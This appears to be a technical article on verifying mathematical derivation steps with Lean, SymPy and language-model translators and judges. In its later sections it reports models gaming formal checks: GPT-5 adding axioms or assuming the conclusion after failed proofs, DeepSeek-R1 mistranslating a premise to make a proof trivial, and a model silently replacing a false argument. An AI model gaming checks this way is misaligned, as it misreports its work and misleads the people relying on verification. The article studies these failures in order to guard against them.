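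The same certificate works in Lean. The premise is sin²t + cos²t = 1, and its coefficient is −⅔ sin t. This also gets around the limitation of `ring` described above, because the premise supplies the connection between sin t and cos t, which `ring` still treats as unrelated.

### How Gröbner bases give the coefficients

For polynomial equations, a computer algebra system can find the coefficients with Gröbner bases, which Bruno Buchberger introduced in a 1965 thesis. The method is a form of long division with several variables.

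Suppose the program ranks x above y. The leading term of x + y − 5 is then x, and the leading term of xy − 6 is xy. Dividing x² + y² − 13 by x + y − 5 gives

x² + y² − 13 = (x − y + 5)(x + y − 5) + 2y² − 10y + 12.

Division stops here, because no term of 2y² − 10y + 12 is a multiple of x or xy. The remainder isn't zero, although the goal does follow from the premises.

The program gets past this by combining the premises so that their leading terms cancel. Multiplying x + y − 5 by y and subtracting xy − 6 gives

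y(x + y − 5) − (xy − 6) = y² − 5y + 6.

This new polynomial is also zero whenever both premises hold, and the remainder is twice this polynomial. Replacing the remainder with 2y(x + y − 5) − 2(xy − 6) and collecting the multiples of x + y − 5 gives (x + y + 5)(x + y − 5) − 2(xy − 6), which is the certificate in the Lean proof.

A Gröbner basis is a set of polynomials completed in this way, so that division leaves no remainder exactly when the goal is a combination of the premises. In this example, x + y − 5 and y² − 5y + 6 form such a basis. Lean needs only the final coefficients to check the step, regardless of how the program found them.

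The coefficients are not unique. In the example, adding xy − 6 to the coefficient of `h₁` and subtracting x + y − 5 from the coefficient of `h₂` gives another valid certificate, because the two changes cancel. In *A Macaulay2-Lean interface for proofs in Lean*, Ballard, Leykin and colleagues connect Lean to Macaulay2, a computer algebra system for research in algebraic geometry, and note that the choice of coefficients affects speed. On one large problem, Macaulay2 found the coefficients in a few seconds, but the longest coefficient had 16,024 terms, and Lean couldn't prove the resulting identity.

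### The current state of polyrith and grind

The `polyrith` tactic used to find these coefficients by sending the premises and the goal to Sage over the internet. It then printed a `linear_combination` line that the user could put into the proof in place of `polyrith`. Mathlib no longer supports the tactic because the server it relied on has shut down.

Ballard and colleagues offer one replacement. *Automated Tactics for Polynomial Reasoning in Lean 4* (Shen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents another, a tactic that can use either Sage or SymPy. Both programs can run locally, so the tactic doesn't need a remote server. It accepts only polynomials with rational coefficients and supports only one term ordering.

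Lean also has its own tactic for these steps, `grind`, which became available in August 2025. The Lean Language Reference's *The grind tactic* compares it to several engines sharing a whiteboard. Each engine reads the facts on the whiteboard and adds new ones, and together they search for a contradiction between the premises and the negation of the goal. If they find one, `grind` produces an ordinary Lean proof for the kernel to check.

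The engine for equations uses a method inspired by Gröbner bases. The Lean Language Reference's *Algebraic Solver (Commutative Rings, Fields)* explains that the engine turns each equation into a replacement rule. For example, xy + x − 2 = 0 becomes the rule "replace xy with −x + 2". The engine combines rules to get new ones, much as the premises above gave y² − 5y + 6. The documentation of Lean's source code shows that the engine's certificate has the form already described, with a coefficient for each premise. In one of the manual's examples, `grind` proves that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = 9 from a + b + c = 3, a² + b² + c² = 5 and a³ + b³ + c³ = 7.

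`grind` can also handle fractions, and it treats zero and nonzero denominators as separate cases. It can therefore prove 1/a + 1/(2a) = 3/(2a) with no hypothesis about a, so a checker still has to test that a ≠ 0.

For most polynomial steps, `grind` now seems the best tactic to try first. Ballard and colleagues have not yet found a problem that their tactic solves and `grind` doesn't. A printed certificate is still useful because a reader can expand it by hand, Lean can recheck it without repeating the search, and the coefficients show which premises mattered. The tactic `grobner`, which Mathlib recommends in place of `polyrith`, uses the algebra engine inside `grind` and doesn't print a certificate.

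Like any prover, `grind` can prove every goal from contradictory premises. A checker can look for this problem by trying to prove 1 = 0 from the premises alone. Shen and colleagues include an example of such a certificate. If x = 0 and xy = 1, then

1 = y × x + (1 − xy),

and both terms on the right are zero.

### Correct steps without a certificate

Some correct steps have no certificate of this kind. The equation x² = 0 implies x = 0, but x is not x² times a polynomial. The square of the goal does have a certificate, since x² = 1 × x². `linear_combination` therefore has an option that raises the goal to a power before checking the coefficients, and the tactics of Shen and colleagues search for a suitable power automatically.

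Other steps depend on the kind of number. For real numbers, x² + y² = 0 implies x = 0, but this fails for complex numbers, for example when x = 1 and y = i. A certificate would prove the step for complex numbers too, so no certificate can exist for x or any power of x. A proof for real numbers has to use the fact that squares are never negative.

Shen and colleagues can also prove that no certificate exists, by showing that division by a Gröbner basis leaves a nonzero remainder. The result is a theorem about polynomials, but it doesn't refute the step, as the example x² = 0 shows.

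### Language-model provers

Some steps need several tactics or a theorem from Mathlib. For instance, a proof that √(2x + 3) = x implies x = 3 has to rule out the extraneous root −1, using the fact that a square root is never negative. A person can write this proof in a few lines, but a checker working through a long derivation needs a program to write the proofs, usually a language model trained for the task. Lean's kernel rejects incorrect proofs, so the model's mistakes only slow the checker down.

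*HERMES* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) puts such a prover inside a system that checks steps while a language model is still solving the problem. One model translates the step into Lean, with earlier verified steps as hypotheses. Lean's built-in solvers and a second model then try to prove the goal and its negation in parallel, within a fixed number of attempts. The system reports that it proved the step, proved its negation, or failed to verify the step. Verification fails if the translation doesn't work or if the prover can prove neither. After a failure, the solving model can continue with caution and check the step itself.

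The system uses as hypotheses the three stored steps whose text is most similar to the current step's. This can leave out a premise that is worded very differently from the step, and a valid counter-proof would then be a false alarm.

### Proving that a step is false

A failed proof search doesn't show that a step is wrong, even when the failure message lists values for the variables. In an example from the Lean manual, `grind` runs with its algebra engine switched off. The premises are x²y = 1 and xy² = y, and the goal is yx = 1. `grind` fails and prints the values x = 2, y = 3, x² = 4 and y² = 6. These values aren't a counterexample, because 3² is 9 and x²y would be 12 instead of 1. They come from the linear arithmetic engine, which treats y and y² as separate unknowns. With the algebra engine switched on, `grind` proves the goal.

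To refute a step in Lean, the checker has to prove the negation of the whole theorem. A step claims that the conclusion holds for all values that satisfy the premises, so its negation says that some values satisfy the premises but not the conclusion. For the incorrect step "x² = 9, so x = 3", the value −3 is enough:

```
theorem root_step_false :
    ¬ ∀ x : ℝ, x^2 = 9 → x = 3 := by
  intro h
  have h₁ := h (-3) (by norm_num)
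  norm_num at h₁
```

The symbol `¬` means "not" and `∀` means "for all". The proof assumes that the step is valid and names this assumption `h`. It then applies `h` to −3, using `norm_num` to prove the premise (−3)² = 9. This gives −3 = 3, which `norm_num` shows is false.

It's easy to negate only the conclusion by mistake. The checker would then try to prove that x² = 9 implies x ≠ 3, which is also false, because x could be 3. It would find neither a proof nor a refutation, and would report an obvious error as inconclusive. If the premises contradict each other, the checker can prove both the conclusion and its negation from them, but it can't refute the whole theorem, because no values satisfy the premises.

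SymPy can find the counterexample. It solves x² = 9 to get 3 and −3, and a checker can pass −3 to Lean as the value to try.

### Choosing between Lean and SymPy

A Lean proof adds the most assurance where computer algebra is most error-prone. When Kaliszyk and Wiedijk asked Maple for the integral of e^(−(x−1)²)/√x from 0 to infinity, its symbolic formula gave about 0.41, while numerical integration gave about 1.97. They say all major computer algebra systems make errors like this.

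The two tools also cover different steps. Lean can check that a line follows from several premises, that an inequality holds, or that a formula is true for every whole number n, all in the same framework. But its algebra tactics need a finished statement to prove. SymPy can compute an integral or solve an equation without being given the answer, and it can test a formula with special functions at a few values even when nobody has a proof.

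SymPy usually takes less work than Lean. The Physics Derivation Graph's Lean theorem holds for all real numbers a and b with b ≠ 0, so other steps can reuse it, but each use must include a proof that the denominator isn't zero. The project's SymPy function doesn't require that proof. Kaliszyk and Wiedijk complained that even adding fractions in a proof assistant took significant experience. Tactics such as `field` have made that task much easier, and most of the remaining effort goes into writing the statement.

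When both tools are available, it makes sense to test the step numerically in SymPy first. The test is fast and catches many wrong steps, on which a prover would use up all its attempts without finding a proof. If the step passes, the checker can try `ring` for an identity or `grind` for a step with premises, and call a language-model prover only if that fails.

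## How translation into Lean changes a step, and how to catch it

Translating a step into Lean can produce a theorem that is easier to prove than the written step, which can let a wrong step pass, or harder to prove, which can make a correct step fail. In the seven examples below, every variable in the written steps is a real number, and Lean accepts all seven theorems as well-formed statements.

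| Change | Written step | Lean theorem | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number type | x² = 9, so x = 3 | The same, but with x a natural number | False pass |
| Missing hypothesis | xy = xz, so y = z (an earlier line gives x ≠ 0) | xy = xz implies y = z | False alarm |
| Added hypothesis | xy = xz, so y = z (no earlier line gives x ≠ 0) | x ≠ 0 and xy = xz imply y = z | False pass |
| Contradictory premises | x = 1 and x < 2, so x² = 3 | x = 1 and x > 2 imply x² = 3 | False pass |
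| Conclusion as a premise | x + y = 5, so x = 3 | x + y = 5 and x = 3 imply x = 3 | False pass |
| Weakened goal | The only solution of x² = 3x is 3 | 3 is a solution of x² = 3x | False pass |
| Misplaced brackets | 2x × 1/(2x) = 1 for x ≠ 0 | 2x × (1/2)x = 1 for x ≠ 0 | False alarm |

A wrong number type is easy to overlook because the formula itself doesn't change. The only sign of the mistake is `(x : ℕ)` where the translator should have written `(x : ℝ)`. With `ℕ`, the theorem is true because −3 is not a natural number.

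Word problems give a translator more to misread. *StepFun-Formalizer* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) discusses a problem in which donuts are sold only by the dozen, each dozen costs $7.49, and a customer wants at least 550 donuts. The cheapest order is 46 dozen, for $344.54. One model wrote a theorem in which n is a multiple of 12, n is at least 550, and the cost is 7.49n. This charges $7.49 for each donut, so the lowest cost would be $4,134.48. The theorem still gave the answer as $344.54, which made a correct solution false in Lean.

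### Which mistranslations are common

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes an open collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, many of them unsolved research problems. Contributors have repaired 291 unfaithful statements and sorted them by cause:

| Kind | Repaired | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | 140 (48%) | A wrong quantifier or connective, or a missing hypothesis |
| Semantic | 103 (35%) | Lean's types or operators don't behave as the translator expected |
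| Implicit convention | 23 (8%) | The source leaves out a condition that experts take for granted |
| Reporting | 15 (5%) | The problem changed as later authors repeated it |
| Syntactic | 9 (3%) | Lean groups the symbols differently |
| Mathematical | 1 (0.3%) | The source itself contains a mathematical error |

One of the semantic errors was in a definition of polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. The Lean version required the coefficient of xⁱ to be odd for every natural number i. But a polynomial has coefficient 0 for every power above its degree, and 0 is even, so no polynomial satisfied the definition. The corrected version requires odd coefficients only for i up to the degree. In one of the syntactic errors, a misplaced bracket put "= ∞" inside the expression whose upper limit the problem asked about.

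These are only the errors that somebody noticed, and most of the collection is number theory and combinatorics. The proportions may well be different for algebra steps, because a line of algebra rarely contains a quantifier but often involves number types, exponents and unstated conditions.

Reviewers with experience in both Lean and the relevant mathematics check every contribution to the collection, but a later audit of 100 statements found at least 14 that were unfaithful to the original. Seven differed slightly in meaning but were no easier to prove, and four were impossible to prove as written. The other three were weaker than the original, and only these could have led to a false pass.

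Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *FormalRx*, divide mistranslations into 28 categories, which they developed by reading about 2,000 faulty translations. The categories fall into three groups:

- Semantic errors change the mathematical content. Examples are a wrong connective, a wrong exponent or coefficient, and a bound mistaken for a maximum that the function reaches.
- Constraint errors change where the statement applies. They affect the allowed values of a variable, the range of a sum, the premises, the conclusion or a helper definition.
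- Implementation errors come from Lean's own rules, such as truncated subtraction or the order in which Lean applies operators.

When an error fits several categories, its specific cause takes priority over its location, so a wrong connective in the conclusion is classified as a wrong connective. The list is a good checklist for reviewers, but it provides little evidence of how common each error is in practice, because Wang and colleagues had a language model plant the errors in the dataset they built from it.

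### Silent repair

A translator can also hide an error by correcting it. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra Ultra, an OpenAI model, a false proof of the theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and concluded that it was nonnegative because both factors were. When asked to write this argument as a Lean proof that compiles, the model returned a correct proof that used the factorization (x − 1)²(x + 1) instead.

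The theorem is true, so Lean correctly accepted the proof. But the written factorization is false, because at x = 0 the polynomial is 1 and (x − 1)(x + 1)² is −1. The written argument contains another mistake, since x − 1 is negative for every x below 1. Anyone who treated Lean's acceptance as a check of the written proof would have missed both mistakes.

Testing only the roots would not have exposed the false factorization, because the two sides differ by 2 − 2x², which is zero at both 1 and −1.

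Such systems make repairs like this because the model keeps revising its Lean code until Lean accepts a proof of the theorem, and nothing in this loop compares that proof with the written one. If the written argument is wrong, Lean will never accept a faithful translation of it, so the model can succeed only by finding a different argument.

Correct proofs can change in the same way. Bastounis and colleagues gave the model a valid proof that the diagonal entries of A² add up to at least zero for any real symmetric matrix A. The written proof first changed coordinates to make A diagonal. The Lean proof, also valid, used the symmetry of A directly, so Lean never checked the change of coordinates.

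A checker can make repairs much easier to spot by giving every written line its own theorem. The factorization then becomes a goal:

```
theorem factor_step (x : ℝ) :
    x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1) * (x + 1)^2 := by
  ring
```

Here `ring` fails, and substituting x = 0 shows that the statement is false. A model could still correct the factors, but a reader could catch this by comparing one line of Lean with one line of the derivation. In a complete proof of the theorem, the correction may be among hundreds of lines that nobody reads.

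### The Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean proof

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in a much larger project. In 2026, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. It shows that a smooth flow can break down in finite time under a suitable external force. OpenAI published a written paper and a Lean proof.

The Lean proof settles the theorem. According to *Formal Conjectures*, OpenAI took the formal statement from that collection and adapted only the notation and similar technical details. The proof establishes two of the four alternatives in the official description of the Clay Millennium Prize problem. The dispute is about whether the Lean proof also confirms the argument in the written paper.

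One difference is in an estimate for N⁻¹F, the function obtained by undoing a certain derivative N. The paper bounds the first m derivatives of N⁻¹F using m + 4 derivatives of F. The corresponding Lean theorem needs m + 5. Since it assumes more about F, it doesn't prove the estimate in the paper.

The extra derivative comes from a different choice in the proof. Both versions write F as a sum of waves, each labelled by a pair of whole numbers k. If F has r bounded derivatives, the size of each wave falls roughly like 1/|k|ʳ. Taking m derivatives multiplies that size by about |k|ᵐ, and undoing N can multiply it by another |k|. This leaves 1/|k|³ when r = m + 4 and 1/|k|⁴ when r = m + 5. Both choices work because, in two dimensions, the sum over all k is finite for any power above 2. The paper's estimate therefore looks sound, even though Lean checked only the weaker version.

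The other difference is in a bound on the effect of pressure. The paper's bound depends only on one measure of the size of the velocity difference between two solutions. The Lean version also depends on the gradient of that difference, and neither bound can easily replace the other. To prove its bound, the paper cites a known theorem about an operator called the Riesz transform. The Lean proof avoids this theorem by using one more derivative.

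Bastounis and colleagues say they are not claiming the paper is wrong. Their examples show that a reader who wants to reuse one of its lemmas can't rely on the Lean proof of the main theorem and has to check whether Lean proved that particular lemma. Finding a mismatch can be quick when someone knows where to look. When asked about these two passages, GPT-6 Astra Ultra described each mismatch in a little over three minutes.

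### Does undecidability rule out faithful translation?

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can always translate mathematics faithfully. Their example uses a list of polynomials p_e with whole-number coefficients. For each e, let n_e be the smallest natural number n for which p_e(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, x_k, and let r_e = 1/(n_e + 1). A textbook states that (r_e + 1)² = r_e² + 2r_e + 1.

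The algebra is trivial, but r_e exists only if there is an n for which the equation has no solution. If k is at least 9, no algorithm can determine this for every e, not even one that could solve the halting problem (deciding whether a given program ever stops). More complicated versions of the example are harder still, so Bastounis and colleagues call faithful translation harder than any computational problem.

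A translator can get Lean to accept such a claim without establishing whether r_e exists. Suppose the polynomial is x₁ + x₂ − n. The equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0 has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0 for every n, so n_e doesn't exist. But Lean's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty, a default like the one Lean uses for division by zero. That makes n_e = 0 and r_e = 1, and `ring` proves the identity.

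The theorem is correct, but it applies to a translator that must always decide correctly whether a claim can be translated. A step checker can avoid that decision by stating the existence of n_e as a separate goal and returning "inconclusive" if it can't prove or disprove it. This translation is faithful whether or not n_e exists.

The argument is even weaker for a step that consists of an explicit formula. A program can extract the side conditions directly from the formula without determining whether they hold.

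Proving these conditions may still be impossible in general. If a denominator is a polynomial in several natural-number variables, deciding whether it is ever zero is again a question about whole-number solutions, which no algorithm can answer in every case. An algorithm does exist for polynomials in real variables. In either case, if a checker states the condition but fails to prove it, the step is inconclusive, but the checker hasn't mistranslated it.

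Undecidability is also irrelevant to most of the mistranslations described above. For example, substituting x = 2 is enough to distinguish (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals 9, from (x − 1)²(x + 1), which equals 3.

### Compiling and translating back

The simplest safeguard is to compile the Lean statement, which catches invalid syntax, mismatched types and invented names. In the donut example, another model used a Lean function that doesn't exist, which the compiler would report. But a statement can compile and still have the wrong meaning. Bastounis and colleagues give the example of a translator that changes "there are infinitely many odd numbers" to "there are infinitely many prime numbers", and Lean would accept a proof of either statement.

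*CriticLean* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) measured how much compiling helps, using 50 competition problems translated by the model Kimina-Autoformalizer. Human checkers found 38% of the translations correct when the model made one attempt per problem. Letting it retry until its statement compiled raised the figure to only 54%.

Another safeguard is to translate the Lean statement back into English and compare the result with the original. A language model usually makes the comparison. However, the back-translation can hide an error. A theorem about a natural number x might come back as "if x² = 9, then x = 3", which omits the number type and matches the written step exactly. A useful back-translation would have to spell out every number type, hypothesis and bracket. Bastounis and colleagues make a related objection, that someone then has to check whether the back-translation is faithful.

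Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, compared this method with the judgment of Lean experts. They used miniF2F, a set of 488 competition-style problems, and two translation models, Herald and Kimina. These are the shares of translations judged correct on the test half of the original set:

| Translator | Attempts per problem | Back-translation and model judge | Human experts |
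|---|---|---|---|
| Herald | 1 | 49.6% | 55.3% |
| Herald | 128 | 97.5% | 62.7% |
| Kimina | 1 | 58.6% | 88.1% |
| Kimina | 128 | 98.4% | 90.6% |

With one attempt, the automatic method was stricter than the experts, especially for Kimina, but with 128 attempts it rated Herald far too highly. One likely reason is that each extra attempt adds another chance for the judge to accept a wrong translation. But the experts checked only the first translation that compiled for each problem, so part of the gap may come from the judge having more translations to choose from.

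A step checker that retries until a judge approves has the same problem. It should at least record the number of attempts, since a translation that the judge approved after rejecting a hundred others deserves more suspicion than one it approved on the first attempt.

### Language models as judges

A judge can also compare the written statement with the Lean statement directly. Peng and colleagues tested models on 250 correct and 250 incorrect translations. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate, accepted 43 of the incorrect translations and rejected 11 of the correct ones. GPT-4o accepted 150 of the incorrect ones. Most models in the test were much more likely to accept a wrong translation than to reject a correct one. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

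Suppose a translator gets 20 of the 200 steps in a derivation wrong. A judge with Gemini's error rates would accept about three of the 20 and reject about eight of the 180 correct translations. That would reduce the undetected mistranslations from 20 to about three, but Lean would still check the wrong statement for those three steps.

Filtering translations with a judge also leaves some problems with no accepted translation. Peng and colleagues trained their own judge and used it to filter Kimina's translations, which raised the share of correct results on the same 50 problems from 54% to 84%. In a separate run on 500 problems, the first translation passed the judge for only 12.6% of problems. After 200 attempts, 47.2% still had no translation that passed.

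Wang and colleagues trained a small model, FormalRx-8B, to explain its verdicts by giving the error's category, its location in the Lean code and a suggested correction. On their own test set, it located the error correctly 75% of the time and gave a suitable correction 73% of the time. These explanations are easier to check than a bare verdict of "unfaithful", because a reader can look at the location given.

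Wang and colleagues report that FormalRx-8B achieved an F1 score of 0.88 when judging whether translations were correct. F1 combines the share of errors a model catches with the share of its flags that are right, and a perfect score is 1. But about three quarters of the translations in the test were wrong, so a model could score well by flagging nearly everything. DeepSeek-V3.2 did almost exactly that and scored 0.86. FormalRx-8B was more selective. It caught 84% of the wrong translations, and the published figures imply that it flagged about 18% of the correct ones.

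The model did worse on real errors than on planted ones. On ConsistencyCheck, a set of real translations labelled by people, it caught 65% of the wrong translations, but almost half of the translations it flagged were correct. Its F1 score fell to 0.60, below the 0.74 of GPT-5-mini, a general-purpose model. On another outside test it scored 0.50. A model trained on artificial mistakes seems to learn partly to detect features specific to those mistakes.

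AI review of AI translations can also fail on a large scale. Bastounis and colleagues report that Meta announced in 2026 that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, relying mainly on other AI systems to check the meaning. Lean users soon objected. One examined a book in which Meta claimed to have formalized 56% of the target statements and couldn't find a single accurate formalization.

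### Comparing with another translation

If a trusted Lean version of a statement already exists, a program can test whether a new translation is equivalent to it. Wu and colleagues do this by having Lean try to prove each statement from the other. Any two true theorems imply each other, so the proofs must be restricted. For example, `ring` can prove (x + 1)² = x² + 2x + 1 without using an unrelated identity given as a premise. The test therefore allows only one simple search tactic, `exact?`, and requires each proof to use the other statement.

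By this test, Wu and colleagues' best model translated 40.5% of the problems correctly on one benchmark and 26.7% on another. The true figures are probably higher, since such a limited tactic will miss some equivalent statements. The reference statements can also be wrong. Ospanov and colleagues found that the Lean and English versions disagreed for more than half of the problems in miniF2F, and that 16 of the Lean statements were unprovable.

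A new derivation almost never comes with reference statements. Without them, one option is to translate each step several times, group the equivalent versions and choose one from the largest group. Wu and colleagues did this with 16 translations from Kimina and raised its score on the easier benchmark from 35.1% to 45.9%. Voting helps with occasional errors, but if the model mistranslates a phrase the same way most of the time, voting will select the wrong translation.

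For algebra, SymPy can provide an independent translation. A fixed parser converts the written formula into a SymPy expression, and the checker evaluates that expression and the Lean formula at the same values. With the repaired factorization, the written right-hand side gives −1 at x = 0, but the Lean version gives 1, so the model must have changed the formula. This works even when the written line is false, because it compares two translations of the same expression rather than the two sides of the equation. It doesn't check number types or hypotheses, so someone still has to read those.

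### Sanity lemmas and attempted disproofs

A sanity lemma is a small fact that should be true if a definition or statement has the intended meaning. *Formal Conjectures* encourages contributors to prove such facts about every new definition. Test lemmas and basic facts about definitions make up 36.4% of the collection. For the polynomials with odd coefficients, a suitable lemma would be that 1 + x is such a polynomial. This lemma fails under the faulty definition because the coefficient of x² is 0.

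Similar tests work for single steps. The checker can look for values that satisfy all the hypotheses, and can also apply the theorem to values that the derivation allows. If x is meant to be a real number, the theorem should apply to both −3 and 1/2, but Lean will reject −3 if the translator declared x as a natural number. *Formal Conjectures* doesn't report how many errors its lemmas catch, and they can catch only errors that somebody thought to test for.

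Trying to disprove a statement can expose mistakes that nobody anticipated. Google DeepMind's prover AlphaProof regularly tries to prove and disprove statements in the collection, and when people inspect the results, they mostly find mistranslations. This suggests that when Lean refutes a step, a step checker should substitute the counterexample into the written line. If the written line holds there, the translation is wrong, and the checker shouldn't report the step as the writer's error.

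Failing to find a disproof is weak evidence that a statement is faithful. AlphaProof disproved none of the 100 audited statements in ten runs, even though four of them are impossible to prove as written. A disproof also can't reveal that a statement is too weak, because a weakened version of a true statement is still true. To find those, it's better to look for suspiciously easy proofs, such as ones that never use a premise the written step depends on.

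### Separating the translator from the prover

If one model writes both the statement and the proof, it can make its own task easier by changing the statement. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, tested whether models do this. They gave 303 logic problems in English, each with premises and a conclusion, to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. The models had to translate each problem into Lean, then either prove the conclusion, prove its negation, or report that they could do neither.

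Kim and colleagues found no sign of systematic cheating, even when they told the models which answer to prove. If that answer was wrong, the models usually reported failure. Another model classified the translations in 124 cases where a proof led to a wrong answer, and judged 95 of them faithful. Unfaithful translations were more common when the prompt hinted that a literal translation might not be enough, but there were only 17 of them. The study used logic problems without algebra, and the classifying model missed some errors.

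One precaution is to write the statement in one stage and prove it in another, but this can fail. When Kim and colleagues tried it, GPT-5 added new axioms during the proof stage in 107 of 909 runs, despite being told not to change the statement. In 59 of those runs, it assumed the conclusion. This tended to happen after earlier proof attempts had failed. DeepSeek-R1 added an axiom only once, but it sometimes mistranslated a premise in the first stage in a way that made the proof easy.

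In one problem, the premise was that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion was that it won the most medals at the last summer Olympics. The proof also needs the fact that those Olympics took place in Tokyo and a rule connecting the place with the event. GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully, couldn't finish the proof and added the conclusion as an axiom, although it then reported its answer as uncertain. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as the conclusion, which made the proof trivial, and the judge did not detect the change.

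GPT-5's additions are easy to prevent. In the experiment, the prover returned a complete Lean file, so it could edit the statement. A checker can keep its own copy of the approved statement, accept only a proof from the prover, and reject any axioms beyond Lean's standard ones. Tools such as Comparator and SafeVerify, which *Formal Conjectures* uses alongside the kernel, guard against subtler changes to the surrounding definitions.

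DeepSeek-R1's mistake happened before the proof began, so locking the statement would only have preserved it. The person or program approving a statement needs to trace each hypothesis back to a line of the derivation and confirm that the two mean the same thing. It's best to do this before anyone attempts a proof, since a finished proof can make a questionable translation look more trustworthy than it is.

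## How well step checkers perform, and what they cost

Researchers have tested step checkers in two main ways. Some compared a checker's verdicts with the known errors in a set of solutions. Others used a checker to choose or improve a language model's answers, and counted how many answers were right. An improvement in final answers is weak evidence that the checker finds wrong steps, because a checker can choose well among five solutions by scoring a good one above the bad ones, without locating any mistakes.

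Most of the models in these tests date from 2024 and 2025 and are now well behind the best ones. The test designs and the kinds of mistakes the checkers made are less outdated than the scores.

### Telling right solutions from wrong ones

Zhou and Zhang tested their checker, MATH-VF, on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. Four language models wrote solutions. DeepSeek-V3 then translated each solution into formal statements and judged those statements, calling SymPy and the logic solver Z3 when needed. For comparison, DeepSeek-V3 also judged the original solutions step by step without tools.

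| Author of the solutions | Its solutions that were correct | Right verdicts, no tools | Right verdicts, MATH-VF |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 80.2% | 90.6% | 93.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89.5% | 89.5% | 95.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 82.6% | 87.9% | 92.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 79.3% | 89.3% | 94.3% |

Accuracy of 92% to 96% is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the solutions were correct. A checker that answered "correct" every time would score 79% to 90% (second column). On DeepSeek-V3's own solutions, the model without tools did no better than that, while MATH-VF beat it by 6.2 points. Elsewhere, MATH-VF's margin was 9.8 to 15 points.

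The scores also combine false passes and false alarms, and the difference matters to someone using a checker to decide which solutions to read. Of 1,000 solutions by DeepSeek-V3, 105 would be wrong, and MATH-VF would misjudge 43 of the 1,000. If all 43 were false alarms, it would have caught every wrong solution, but if all were false passes, it would have missed 41% of them.

MATH-VF's improvement over the plain model also can't all be attributed to SymPy and Z3. The system rewrites the solution as small formal statements and gives the judge only the premises each one needs, which helps a language model even without tools. The language model also still makes the final decision.

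Full formal proof did much worse in the same experiment. DeepSeek-V3 translated each problem and solution into Coq, the proof assistant now called Rocq, and fewer than 10% of the correct solutions passed. The published scores for this method, 2.2% to 6.8%, are probably the share of correct solutions that Coq accepted. They can't be the share of right verdicts, because a checker that rejected everything would score at least 10.5% by that measure. A Coq proof has to fill in every detail, while MATH-VF lets the judge accept small gaps. DeepSeek-V3 had also seen only a few examples of what to write.

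ProcessBench is a more direct test, because people have marked the earliest wrong step in each faulty solution. The checker must find that step or report that there is none. The score, also called F1, is the harmonic mean of the checker's accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, so a checker that marks every solution correct scores zero. MATH-VF averaged 74.1, compared with 78.3 for a process reward model, a language model trained to score individual steps.

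| Source of the problems | Trained reward model | MATH-VF |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 87.3 | 77.2 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 80.6 | 73.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 74.3 | 76.1 |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad level) | 71.1 | 69.5 |

The trained model loses 16 points between the easiest set and the hardest, while MATH-VF loses about 8. Zhou and Zhang think MATH-VF drops less because it splits solutions into smaller steps, so harder problems have more steps but not harder ones. This explanation fits the idea behind step checking. It also suggests that MATH-VF's mistakes on school problems come from something other than the mathematics, and translation is an obvious candidate.

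### A calculator that misses most errors

A checker built from sound parts can still miss most of the errors it is meant to find. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) introduces five automatic judges for solutions to olympiad-level inequality problems. One judge looks for calculation errors by using a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to pick out the numerical equations in a solution and write Python code to test each one, with SymPy handling fractions where possible.

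On a development set that people had labelled, this judge had an accuracy of 71%, a precision of 68% and a recall of 98%. Recall here is the share of solutions free of calculation errors that the judge passed. The detailed figures are consistent with 79 solutions, 47 free of calculation errors and 32 faulty. On those counts, the judge passed 46 of the 47 good solutions, but it also passed 22 of the 32 faulty ones and so caught only 10.

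This reading assumes that a "positive" is a solution without errors, which is almost certainly right. If a "positive" were a solution with an error, the judge would have caught nearly every error but flagged 86% of all solutions, whereas on the main test it flagged only about 7%.

Many of the misses occur because the judge's instructions exclude anything with a variable in it, along with inequalities and approximate equations. An error in expanding (a + b)³ would never reach the Python code. The judge also accepts a difference of up to 0.01, so it would pass 1/7 = 0.14. More capable models scored about the same in this role, with OpenAI's o3 reaching 71% and o4-mini 74%.

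Even the worked example in the paper's appendix is a false pass. A solution defines φ(t) = t + 27/t³ + 2/3 and then writes

φ(3) = 3 + 27/27 + 2/3 = 4.

The sum is 14/3, about 4.67. The judge's code adds 3 and 27/27, leaves out the 2/3, and confirms that the result is 4. Whoever prepared the example may have made the mistake, but it is the kind a translating model makes when it has access to the expected answer.

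Sheng and colleagues report that about 7% of solutions contained a calculation error, averaged over the language models in their main comparison. The true share is probably considerably higher, because the judge missed many errors during development.

### How many steps Lean can prove

The best-documented numbers for Lean come from Safe, the system by Liu and colleagues that turns each step into its own theorem. Llama 3.1, a small open model, wrote several solutions to each of 500 competition problems. GPT-4o translated the steps into Lean, and DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, a model trained to write Lean proofs, had up to 16 attempts at each theorem.

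| Stage | Steps | Share of all steps |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the model | 43,652 | 100% |
| Translated into valid Lean | 30,809 | 70.6% |
| Proved | 25,017 | 57.3% |

(The paper gives the share translated as 72.2%, which doesn't match its own counts.) The prover succeeded on 81.2% of the theorems it received, so only 57% of all steps were proved. The 12,843 steps with no theorem include failed translations, but also remarks and repetitions that GPT-4o judged not worth checking, so the share of real mathematical steps that Lean confirmed is somewhat higher than 57%.

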